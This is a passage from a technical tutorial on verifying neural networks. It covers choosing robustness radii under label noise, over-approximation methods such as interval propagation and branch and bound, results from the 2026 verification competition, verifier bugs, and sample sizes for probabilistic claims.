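For one coordinate, r′ is 80% of r, but for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 0.05% of r. If r is 2/255, or two steps on the brightness scale, r′ is about a thousandth of one step. Such a small r′ explains why the looser property reduces accuracy so little on images. Networks trained for it reached 90.63% on CIFAR-10, within about 0.2 points of the ceiling that Zhang and Sun computed. But it also means that passing guarantees almost nothing about the worst case. The property suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, but it is a poor defence against someone who searches for the exceptions.

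The best classifier for this property gives each input the most common class in its neighbourhood. Zhang and Sun approximated this classifier with a vote among 100 random neighbours, which improved the result in every test, by up to 5.3 points. However, a team that deploys the vote has to verify it together with the network.

### How far apart the classes are

If inputs from different classes are far apart, a large radius does no harm. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest distance between images with different labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. Distance is again the largest change in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

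| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

Every distance between examples with different labels is more than twice the usual radius, so their neighbourhoods don't overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier with perfect robust accuracy then exists. It gives each input the class of the nearest example. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an example moves by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its predicted class stays the same.

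This conflicts with the ceiling for CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2/255, neighbourhoods overlap only if two images are within 0.016 of each other, and the closest pair with different labels is 13 times further apart. The ceiling can therefore hold only for new images that lie between the existing ones. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information and that people disagree about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 test images. But they put the Bayes error at no more than 5.2%, so ambiguity explains only a small part of the 32.5 points between the ceiling and 100%, and the rest depends on the estimated densities.

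However, these distances are weak evidence of whether the labels are right. In Peterson and colleagues' data, most people chose a different class from the label for about 80 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the distances reflected real differences between classes, these images should be close to training images of the class that people chose, but each is at least 0.22 away from all of them. Any two photographs differ noticeably in at least one pixel, so the classes would look well separated even with many wrong labels.

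Exact duplicates with different labels are the exception. Yang and colleagues left out three SVHN images before computing the figure of 0.094, because one image appeared twice with different labels and another was extremely noisy. The ImageNet subset had three such pairs. No radius works for an image with conflicting labels, so a team that runs this check should treat the closest pairs as candidates for relabelling.

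### Proofs that cover a change of class

The distances between recorded images also say nothing about the altered images in between. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the quantity that matters, the size of the smallest change that alters an image's true class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a class other than O(x) }

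O(x) is the class that people would give the image x. A change that only makes the image unrecognisable doesn't count as a change of class. If the radius exceeds ε*(x), local robustness requires the network to misclassify some image in the neighbourhood. When people already find x ambiguous, ε*(x) is close to zero, so almost any radius is too large for a property that accepts only one label.

To see how large ε*(x) is for MNIST, researchers altered digits so that people would read them as different digits. A program made some of the alterations by moving each digit towards a similar digit of another class, and one researcher made others by hand in an image editor. Forty people then classified the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

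| Largest change to any pixel | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% succeeded | 26% succeeded |
| 0.4 | 37% succeeded | 88% succeeded |

A radius of 0.3 passes the distance check, since twice the radius, 0.6, is less than 0.737. Even so, people changed their answer for about a quarter of the digits altered by hand. That fraction is a lower bound, because a more skilful editor might have succeeded more often.

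Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 images altered by the program at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected of a network that never changes its answer. The proof was correct, but it showed that the network keeps its label under changes that turn one digit into another.

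Networks trained to resist larger changes did worse on these images. On the images that the program successfully altered at 0.3, a network with no robustness training agreed with people 33% of the time, and one trained to resist changes of 0.3 never did. Shifting and rotating the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it. MNIST is an extreme case, because researchers can train networks to resist large changes to its images. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people. Verification commonly uses much smaller radii, of 2/255 and 8/255.

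### When a network memorises wrong labels

A wrong label in the training data has no effect on ε*(x), but it can make the property false at a sensible radius. If a network is trained until it fits every label, it gives the wrong class at each mislabelled training input. Any correctly classified input within the radius of a mislabelled one then has a counterexample in its neighbourhood, so no verifier can prove that the network is robust there.

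In low dimensions, very few wrong labels are enough to destroy robustness. Suppose the one-dimensional example has 1,000 training inputs, about 50 of them with flipped labels. For a typical input well inside class A, the interval within 0.1 contains 100 training inputs, and the chance that all their labels are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The network is therefore robust almost nowhere, although it may still be right about almost every new input if each wrong region is tiny.

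Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved the first general result of this kind, for data that form dense clusters of a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed that condition. Their theorem concerns a choice between two classes and uses the following quantities:

- ρ is the radius, and R_ρ(f) is the probability that the classifier f gives a wrong class somewhere within ρ of a random input, judged by that input's true class.
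- C is any bounded region of inputs, μ(C) is the probability that an input falls in it, and N is the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it.
- m is the number of training examples, and η is the probability that each label is flipped.

If

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) · η)) · log(2N / δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f that fits all m labels has

R_ρ(f) ≥ μ(C) / 4

Once there are enough training examples, any classifier that fits the wrong labels has a failure within ρ of at least a quarter of the inputs in the region. The proof picks out balls of radius ρ/2 that each contain a good share of the inputs. With enough training data, each of these balls almost certainly contains a mislabelled example, which is within ρ of every other point in the ball.

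For the one-dimensional example, 20 intervals of length 0.1 cover the whole range, so N = 20. With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 21,400 examples, although problems already appeared with 1,000 in the direct calculation. For images, the required number is impossibly large because N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Paleka and Sanyal estimate more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples for MNIST at a radius of 0.2. They also show that no general theorem can do much better, since some classifiers can fit very many wrong labels while keeping each wrong region tiny.

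Real networks nevertheless become much less robust when trained on only 50,000 noisy MNIST images, so something about how they learn must make the wrong regions larger. Sanyal and colleagues looked for the cause in a simple task, built by copying one image of a 0 and one of a 1 and adding random noise to each copy. When they flipped some training labels, test error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise rates, but successful attacks became far more common. Most of these attacks lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows theoretically that fitting noise can make a model extremely vulnerable even when the true function is robust.

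These experiments flip labels at random, but human mistakes reduce robustness less. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 labels that combine three people's answers, about 9% of which are wrong. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, while random flips at the same rate clearly reduced robustness. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them. An engineer who simulates label noise with random flips will probably overestimate how much human labelling errors reduce robustness.

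Training for robustness only partly prevents memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 MNIST training images, or 9,000 images. Ordinary training fitted all of them. A network trained against attacks misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. It therefore still gave the recorded label for about 8,000 of the randomly labelled images. Only around 900 of the random labels would have been right by chance, so most of those 8,000 were wrong. The same training fails to fit rare images with correct labels, which lowers accuracy on similar test images. Stopping training early also reduces memorisation, because networks learn mislabelled examples last.

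### Setting the radius

An engineer can set the radius in five steps:

1. Before running the verifier, write down the largest disturbance that the system has to tolerate, such as a sensor error of 0.1. This is the radius that the application needs.
2. Find every pair of inputs with different labels that are closer together than twice this radius, and have people recheck both without seeing the recorded labels. If one label is wrong, correct it. If both labels are defensible for the same input, use a set of admissible labels. If both labels are right, reduce the two radii until their sum is less than the distance between the inputs.
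3. Ask experts to alter a random sample of inputs, within the radius, so that the true class changes. If they succeed, choose a smaller radius, separately for each class if necessary, and test it on a fresh sample. If they fail on all of 300 inputs, the team can be 95% confident that they would succeed on at most 1% of inputs.
4. If the resulting radius is smaller than the one the application needs, report the difference. Shrinking the radius does not shrink the sensor error. In the one-dimensional example, a reading of 1.02 with an error of up to 0.1 may come from either class, and no network can tell which. The system needs a better sensor or a safe response to both.
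5. Run the verifier and compare each counterexample with the nearby training inputs. If one of them has a wrong label, correct it and retrain. Reducing the radius until the proof succeeds would only hide the fault.

The third step takes the most work, but the second cannot replace it. For MNIST, the distances between digits would allow any radius up to 0.368, but altering digits by hand rules out 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to alter digits within the usual radius of 0.1, so a team that wants to rely on that radius would have to run the test itself.

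## Choosing what to over-approximate

Even after an engineer has set the radius, a proof involves sets that nobody can describe exactly, such as the images a camera will deliver or the outputs a large network can produce for them. The usual approach is to over-approximate each set with a larger one that contains it. A property proved for the whole larger set also holds for the original, but the larger set may contain a violation that could never happen.

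### Which errors are safe

Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, write verification as the inclusion

f(φ) ⊆ ψ

where φ is the set of inputs in the precondition, f(φ) is the set of outputs the network produces for them, and ψ is the set of outputs that the postcondition allows. Enlarging φ or f(φ) makes the inclusion harder to satisfy, so a proof remains valid. Enlarging ψ makes it easier to satisfy, so anyone unsure about ψ should make it too small.

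Noisy labels add two more uncertain sets: the labels that may be true and the networks that training could have produced from different labels.

| Uncertain set | Safe error | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the network will meet | Too large | Counterexamples that never occur |
| Outputs the network can produce | Too large | "Unknown" for true properties |
| Admissible labels, strict property | Too large | A property that few or no networks satisfy |
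| Admissible labels, lenient property | Too small | Defensible answers count as errors |
| Networks that training could have produced | Too large | Stable predictions remain unproved |

As in the box-edge example, widening the set of admissible labels is safe only for the strict property.

An error in the unsafe direction can lead to a false proof. SobolBox, a tool described in Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition, carries this risk by design. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling inputs and searching for extreme values, so the estimated range may be too narrow. In the tool's own description, its proofs are therefore "high-confidence but unsound".

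### Interval propagation

The simplest way to enclose a network's outputs is interval propagation, which replaces every number in the calculation with a range. Consider the function

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

where ReLU(z) is the usual name for max(0, z), and x lies between 0 and 1. Neither ReLU changes its input here, so the output is always (x + 1) − x = 1. Suppose the property to prove is f(x) ≥ 0.5. Interval propagation works as follows:

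1. x + 1 lies in [1, 2], so ReLU(x + 1) does too.
2. x lies in [0, 1], so ReLU(x) does too.
3. The difference is at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so f(x) lies in [0, 2].

The lower bound of 0 doesn't prove the property, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because interval propagation ignores that both terms depend on the same x. The first term equals 1 only at x = 0 and the second only at x = 1, so they can't both equal 1.

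Splitting the range in half restores part of this information. For x in [0, 0.5], the first term lies in [1, 1.5] and the second in [0, 0.5], so the difference lies in [0.5, 1.5]. For x in [0.5, 1], the terms lie in [1.5, 2] and [0.5, 1], and the difference again lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the two halves together prove the property.

With n equal pieces, the bounds are 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n. Proving f(x) ≥ 0.99 therefore takes 100 pieces, and no number of pieces proves f(x) ≥ 1, although that bound is true. The number of boxes to check also grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each of five inputs needed 100 pieces, the verifier would have to check 10 billion.

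### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so the bounds still depend on x. For x in [0, 1], the two terms are exactly x + 1 and x, so their difference is 1 and the verifier needs no splitting.

A ReLU neuron needs approximating only if its input can be either positive or negative, in which case researchers call it unstable. If the input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

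αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the graph.

Suppose x now ranges from −2 to 1, and the property is f(x) ≥ −0.1. It holds, because the true minimum is 0. Both neurons are unstable, and the formula gives

f(x) ≥ α(x + 1) − (x + 2)/3

The best choice is α = 1/3, which gives a lower bound of −1/3. This is tighter than the interval bound of −1, but it still doesn't prove the property. The competition's winning tool, αβ-CROWN, searches for good values of α automatically.

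Branch and bound finishes the proof by dividing the problem into cases. In this example, the verifier can split on the sign of x:

- If x ≥ 0, both terms are exact and f(x) = 1.
- If x ≤ 0, the second term is 0, so f(x) = ReLU(x + 1), which is never negative.

Both cases satisfy the property. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting any case it can't settle, either by dividing the range of an input or by fixing the sign of a neuron's input. It stops when it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. There can be 2ⁿ cases with n unstable neurons, but good bounds let the verifier settle many of them early.

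The number of splits depends on the network as well as the verifier. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) note that every nonlinear step adds an approximation error, and these errors accumulate in large networks. They therefore train networks to have small output sets, so that a fast method can verify them without splitting. Their method encloses the outputs in zonotopes, shapes that keep some of the relationships between values that intervals lose.

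The example function has the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c, which is never negative. Troxell and colleagues built image networks from many such pairs to test whether verifiers could prove this. All 46 properties they tested were true, and five leading verifiers each proved between 31 and 36 of them with ten minutes for each problem.

### Input sets that contain impossible inputs

An input set that is too large causes a different problem. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, and a network computes

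f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 1) − ReLU(x₂)

Both readings lie between 0 and 1, and in operation they never differ by more than 0.1, so the output is always at least 0.9. But if the precondition requires only that each reading lie between 0 and 1, it also allows x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, for which the output is 0. The verifier then rejects the network for violating f ≥ 0.5, even though this input never occurs in operation. Tightening the relaxation or splitting further cannot prevent this, because the input is a genuine counterexample under that precondition.

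Adding |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1 to the precondition fixes this. Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format can express such constraints between variables, but version 1.0 gave them little support, which encouraged people to describe inputs as boxes.

In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves by about 10 micrometres or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. The size of the movement alone determines the whole image, but the specification uses a box, which gives each of the 5,376 pixel values its own range. The box therefore includes impossible images, in which one pixel looks as if the camera had moved forwards and the next as if it had moved back. Because the movements are so small, the boxes are too, and the best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties. Larger movements would need wider boxes, which would include more impossible images.

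The other benchmark, safeNLP, uses sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. Its creators generated variations of each sentence, converted each variation into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. Each property requires the classifier to give the same answer throughout a box. The best tools proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. Many points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so the counterexamples don't show that the classifier misclassifies 662 real sentences.

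The safeNLP boxes can also be too small. Each box over-approximates only the variations that a program generated, so a user may phrase the same question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning, for which the recorded label is wrong.

A generative network can replace the box. In another benchmark, one network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit from a few settings, and a second network classifies them. The verifier treats the two as a single network and considers every combination of settings in a given range. Six tools solved all 72 problems. As with a simulator, the proof covers only the images the generator can produce.

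### Reading "unknown" and checking counterexamples

An "unknown" is not evidence for or against the property. In Yang and Rinard's road example, sampling found an offset error of 9.12 units, and the proved upper bound was 12.66. A property that allows errors up to 13 units is therefore proved, one that allows up to 9 is false, and one that allows up to 11 remains unknown until someone finds an error above 11 or proves a bound of 11 or less.

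Troxell and colleagues suggest a way to find out why a proof failed. Let M be the smallest margin by which the property holds among many sampled inputs, and let L be the lower bound on that margin from interval propagation. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the relative gap is

(M − L) / |M|

In the first example, f(x) is always 1 and the property requires 0.5, so M = 0.5. The interval bound of 0 gives L = −0.5, and the gap is 2. For 16 MNIST problems in their tests, the gap was at least 200,000, which suggests that the interval bounds were extremely loose. If M is close to zero, the network nearly violates the property, and retraining may be a better use of time than further verification. If M is negative, sampling has already found a counterexample.

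When a verifier returns a counterexample, an engineer can check it in four steps:

1. Run the deployed network on the input. If the output satisfies the property, the supposed violation came from a numerical error or a bug.
2. Check that the input lies within the precondition exactly, with no allowance for rounding.
3. Decide whether the input could occur in use. If not, tighten the precondition and run the verifier again.
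4. Ask someone who hasn't seen the recorded label for the right answer. If the network's answer is defensible, correct the label or use a set of admissible labels. Otherwise, the network has made a real mistake.

Loose bounds and label error can also reduce the same tolerance. In the earlier distance example, a label error of up to 0.3 m was one reason the output had to stay within 0.5 m of the label. If the verifier overstates the network's deviation by 0.2 m, only a network that actually stays within 0.3 m can pass. More computing time may remove the verifier's 0.2 m overstatement, but reducing the label error requires better evidence about the true distance.

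### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Kaulen and colleagues reported 16 benchmarks in the competition's main track in 2025. In 2026 there were 24, with 3,373 problems. αβ-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and received no penalties for wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

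αβ-CROWN's results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters per network | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained for certification | 27 | 11 | 22 |
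| Vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change, which leaves the verifier little to bound. The transformers are tiny, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ordinary image networks, and these are harder to bound.

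These rates don't predict how often a proof will succeed on an ordinary test image, because people who propose benchmarks often remove easy problems. The classifiers trained for certification provide a better estimate, because their creator also ran αβ-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it left 5% of the 60,000 problems undecided, with a range of 1.3% to 14.3% across networks. It would probably leave more undecided on networks without such training.

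Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than αβ-CROWN, and received full marks. It may use a better method, but false proofs are hard to detect on this benchmark because its creators removed problems with known counterexamples. In the benchmark with slanted digits, ACT lost points on seven of the eight problems for which other tools found counterexamples. Its transformer results therefore need independent confirmation.

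### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main track. Some penalties were for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample rather than for a false proof. Agate had 955 penalties, partly because of a bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the input limits, which effectively enlarged the input set. If a property held for every x up to 1 but failed at 1.00001, one tool could prove the property while another submitted 1.00001 as a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct. The organisers now require the input to satisfy the precondition exactly. They still allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, but a counterexample that needs this tolerance can't overrule another tool's proof.

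Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers on 225 problems whose properties were all true by construction. Three of the verifiers reported eight false violations in total. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances, for example when the radius was 99.9% of the largest one for which the property held. Running the network on the supposed counterexample can expose such an error.

When a verifier reports a false proof, an engineer has no input to check. In separate tests, Troxell and colleagues found a bug that could cause such a proof. One part of the faulty tool checked the other classes in turn to see whether each could outscore the required one, but it kept only the last result. If an 8 could outscore the required 1 but a 9 could not, the tool could report the property as proved. Properties with sets of admissible labels also require the verifier to rule out several classes, so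 the same bug could affect them. The developers have since fixed it.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three faults in a certifier by Leino and others that relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's scores can change. The certifier computed constants that were far too small for some networks with small weights. It also certified any output in which all the scores were equal, even though the slightest change could then alter the prediction. Rounding could also reduce the constants to zero for networks with tiny weights.

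To show how serious the first fault was, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those in the next. This left the true Lipschitz constants almost unchanged, but the certifier marked 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust. They found counterexamples for 8,682 of these images. They then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it computes valid bounds. The replacement uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the certification calculation.

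The deployed network still rounds its own results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the precision and order of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested in the study. Such networks are deliberate attacks, so the risk is greatest for a team that verifies a network from an untrusted source. For a network the team trained itself, a safety margin is a reasonable precaution. If rounding can change each score by at most 0.001, for example, the property can require the correct class to lead by more than 0.002.

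## Choosing a probabilistic claim and its sample size

Even a correct verifier can't always prove that a property holds for every input. The network may be too complex for the verifier to finish, or the property may fail on a few inputs that almost never occur. An engineer can then make a weaker claim, that the property holds for at least a stated share of inputs. Other requirements are themselves about shares, so no single input can satisfy or violate them. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) gives the example of demographic parity, which compares how often a network approves people from two groups. A common version requires the disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the other group's.

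### Whether correctness should be probabilistic

Mangal, Nori and Orso propose in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that correctness properties of neural networks need to be probabilistic. Their first reason is that inputs come from a real-world distribution, so a failure at a very unlikely input may not matter in practice. Their second is that training is a random process, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on the whole input space.

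The randomness of training is a weak reason to choose a probabilistic claim, because training produces a fixed network, and a property of that network is either true or false. Verifiers have proved many such properties for every input in a region, including 139 for aircraft collision avoidance in the 2026 competition. The unlikelihood of some inputs is a better reason, but it depends on how serious a failure would be and how the inputs arise.

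Rare failures can be the dangerous ones. Suppose a car's camera network is wrong on 0.1% of images, and all of those images show a child crouching by the road. The claim "correct on 99.9% of images" is true, but it measures only how often the network fails, not how much harm the failures do. One remedy is to make a separate claim for each dangerous situation, with inputs drawn only from that situation. A small failure rate can also mean frequent errors. At ten images a second, a rate of 0.1% means one error every 100 seconds on average.

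The claim doesn't apply if someone searches for failures, because an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) accept this objection in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, which estimates failure probabilities by sampling. Against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. Counterexamples may even have a total probability of zero, in which case random sampling will never find one.

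Mangal and colleagues limit their proposal to settings without an attacker. Their definition of probabilistic robustness, in *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019), applies the Lipschitz condition to most pairs of nearby inputs:

P( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the input distribution. The definition needs no labels. It suits networks that read a few sensors but works less well for images, because two photographs drawn at random are almost never close enough to count as a pair.

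### Three different probabilities

A probabilistic claim usually has the form

P(property holds) ≥ 1 − κ, with confidence 1 − α

P is a probability over inputs from a named distribution, and κ is the largest share of those inputs on which the property may fail. The confidence refers to the sampling: if the true failure rate were above κ, the engineer would make the claim from a random sample with probability at most α.

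Some networks add randomness of their own. A dropout network can switch off random neurons each time it runs, and a Bayesian network draws its weights from a distribution, so the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose two networks are both right 90% of the time. The first is random and has a 0.9 probability of being right on every input, while the second is deterministic and is always right on 90% of inputs and always wrong on the rest. Running the random network five times and taking a majority vote raises its accuracy to at least 99.1%, if the runs are independent, but repeated runs don't change the deterministic network's accuracy. A claim about a random network should therefore specify whether its probability covers the inputs, the network's randomness or both.

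Researchers use the word "confidence" for several things, which causes confusion. *PROVEN* (2018) reports that giving up 0.01% of "confidence" allows a larger certified radius than worst-case analysis does, where the 0.01% is a probability over perturbed inputs. Many papers use the word for the probability that a classifier assigns to its own prediction.

### How many samples a claim needs

Suppose the property fails on more than a share κ of inputs. One random input then passes with probability below 1 − κ, and n independent inputs all pass with probability below (1 − κ)ⁿ. The claim has the required confidence if (1 − κ)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − κ) is negative, gives

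n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − κ)

For κ = 0.001 and α = 0.05, this is 2.9957 / 0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2. If 2,995 random inputs all pass, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the property holds for at least 99.9% of inputs.

Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the number of samples only to 6,905. Lowering κ increases it much more, and a limit of one failure in a million takes about 3 million samples at 95% confidence. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network. The exact formula also requires fewer samples than some general-purpose ones. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) describes the Chernoff bound as prominent in statistical verification, but with no failures it would require 5,992 samples for the original claim.

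Each test can be a single run of the network or a proof about the whole neighbourhood of an input. With proofs, the engineer draws 2,995 inputs, runs a verifier to try to prove local robustness around each, and counts every "unknown" as a failure. If all the proofs succeed, the engineer can claim that predictions are stable throughout the neighbourhoods of at least 99.9% of inputs.

One failure weakens the claim considerably. The upper bound p on the failure rate now solves the equation used earlier for wrong labels, with one failure in place of ten errors:

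(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With n = 2,995, p is about 0.00158, so the engineer can claim only 99.84%. A plan that allows one failure and still supports a 99.9% claim needs 4,742 samples.

As in a label audit, the engineer must choose that plan before sampling. Suppose a team tests 2,995 inputs, sees one failure, and continues to 4,742, hoping to see no more. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the team has about a 5.0% chance of passing at the first stage and a 2.6% chance of passing at the second. The confidence is therefore 92.4%, although each stage on its own has 95%. If the team repairs the network instead, it needs a fresh sample, because the repair may have fixed only the inputs already tested.

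Three further conditions can fail without anyone noticing:

- The inputs must be independent. At ten frames a second, 2,995 consecutive video frames cover five minutes of one drive and say little about other roads.
- The inputs must follow the distribution that the network will meet. If the two distributions assign probabilities to some event that differ by as much as Λ, the failure rate in use can reach κ + Λ. With κ = 0.001 and Λ = 0.01, the claim falls from 99.9% to 98.9%.
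- The team must recognise failures correctly, which noisy labels can prevent when the property depends on them.

Sampling can also set a tolerance. If a distance network's largest error in 2,995 random tests is 0.5 m, the same formula gives 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of its errors are no larger than 0.5 m. Statisticians call this 0.5 m bound a tolerance limit. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses tolerance limits to find regions where a network is almost always safe, because listing the safe regions exactly takes too much computation.

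### What each method assumes and proves

| Method | Input distribution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Any that the team can sample | Bound with a stated confidence |
| Multi-level splitting | One with a known formula | Estimate |
| Branch and bound on inputs | One that gives every box a computable probability | Certain range |
| Branch and bound on neurons | Gaussian, or another that can be integrated | Certain range if the integration is exact |
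| Probabilistic hulls | Gaussian | Certain range |
| Duality | Every distribution in a stated set | Certain upper bound |
| Global robustness from one sample | Any that the team can sample | Bound with a stated confidence |

The "certain" results hold for the assumed distribution and are subject to rounding errors, which Boetius and colleagues, for example, do not account for.

### Estimating very rare failures

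Plain sampling is inefficient when failures are very rare. Webb and colleagues instead use multi-level splitting, which moves towards the failures in stages. Let s(x) measure how close an input x is to failing, with s(x) ≥ 0 when x fails.

1. Draw 10,000 inputs and keep the tenth with the highest s. The lowest s among them is the first level.
2. Copy these inputs until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level.
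3. Repeat until the level reaches zero, and multiply together the shares of inputs that passed each level.

If six rounds each keep a tenth of the inputs and 40% of the inputs in the last round fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or four in ten million.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties, 172 had counterexamples, and splitting found at least one for each, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and missed the counterexamples for eight properties, even with 10 billion samples. Those 10 billion passes would still have supported a correct claim that the failure rate was below about three in 10 billion, but they would not have justified concluding that no counterexample existed.

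Splitting can also handle large networks, and Webb and colleagues ran it on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. Any failure it finds is real, but its result is an estimate without a stated confidence. The copied inputs are not independent, so the estimate can be biased and the formula for n doesn't apply.

### Calculating certain bounds on the probability

Branch and bound can produce a range that certainly contains the failure rate. Take the network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), with x spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the property that the output is at most 2.2. The method works as follows:

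- For x from 0 to 0.5, the output is at most 2, so the property holds for at least 50% of inputs.
- For x from 0.75 to 1, the output is at least 2.5, so the property holds for at most 75%.
- Splitting the undecided part again shows that the property holds from 0.5 to 0.5625 and fails from 0.625 to 0.75.

The probability now lies between 56.25% and 62.5%, and further splitting moves these bounds closer to the true value of 60%. For an uneven distribution, the method adds the probabilities of the pieces instead of their lengths.

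Boetius and colleagues applied this method to collision-avoidance networks from the ACAS Xu family, which have five inputs. They measured how often three of the networks violated a safety property when every input in a region was equally likely.

| Network | Certain range after one minute | Certain range after one hour | Exact rate | Upper bound with 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 3.61% (65 s) |
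| 4,9 | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5,8 | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.52% (57 s) |

The last two columns come from other tools. The statistical upper bounds are looser than the certain ones after an hour, and for two of the three networks they are looser even than the certain ones after a minute, but this is due to the particular statistical tool. Testing 100,000 random inputs would estimate the rate for network 4,3 to within about 0.07 percentage points with 95% confidence, which is tighter than the result of an hour of branch and bound. Certain bounds take a lot of computation, so they are worth computing mainly when even a small chance of an unlucky sample is unacceptable.

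Running time also rises quickly with the number of inputs. On networks that predict income from census data, Boetius and colleagues needed less than 30 minutes with seven inputs but more than an hour with eight. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the signs of neurons instead of the ranges of inputs, which works better for images. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. For some distributions, however, it may have to estimate the probability of each piece by sampling, and the resulting range is then no longer certain.

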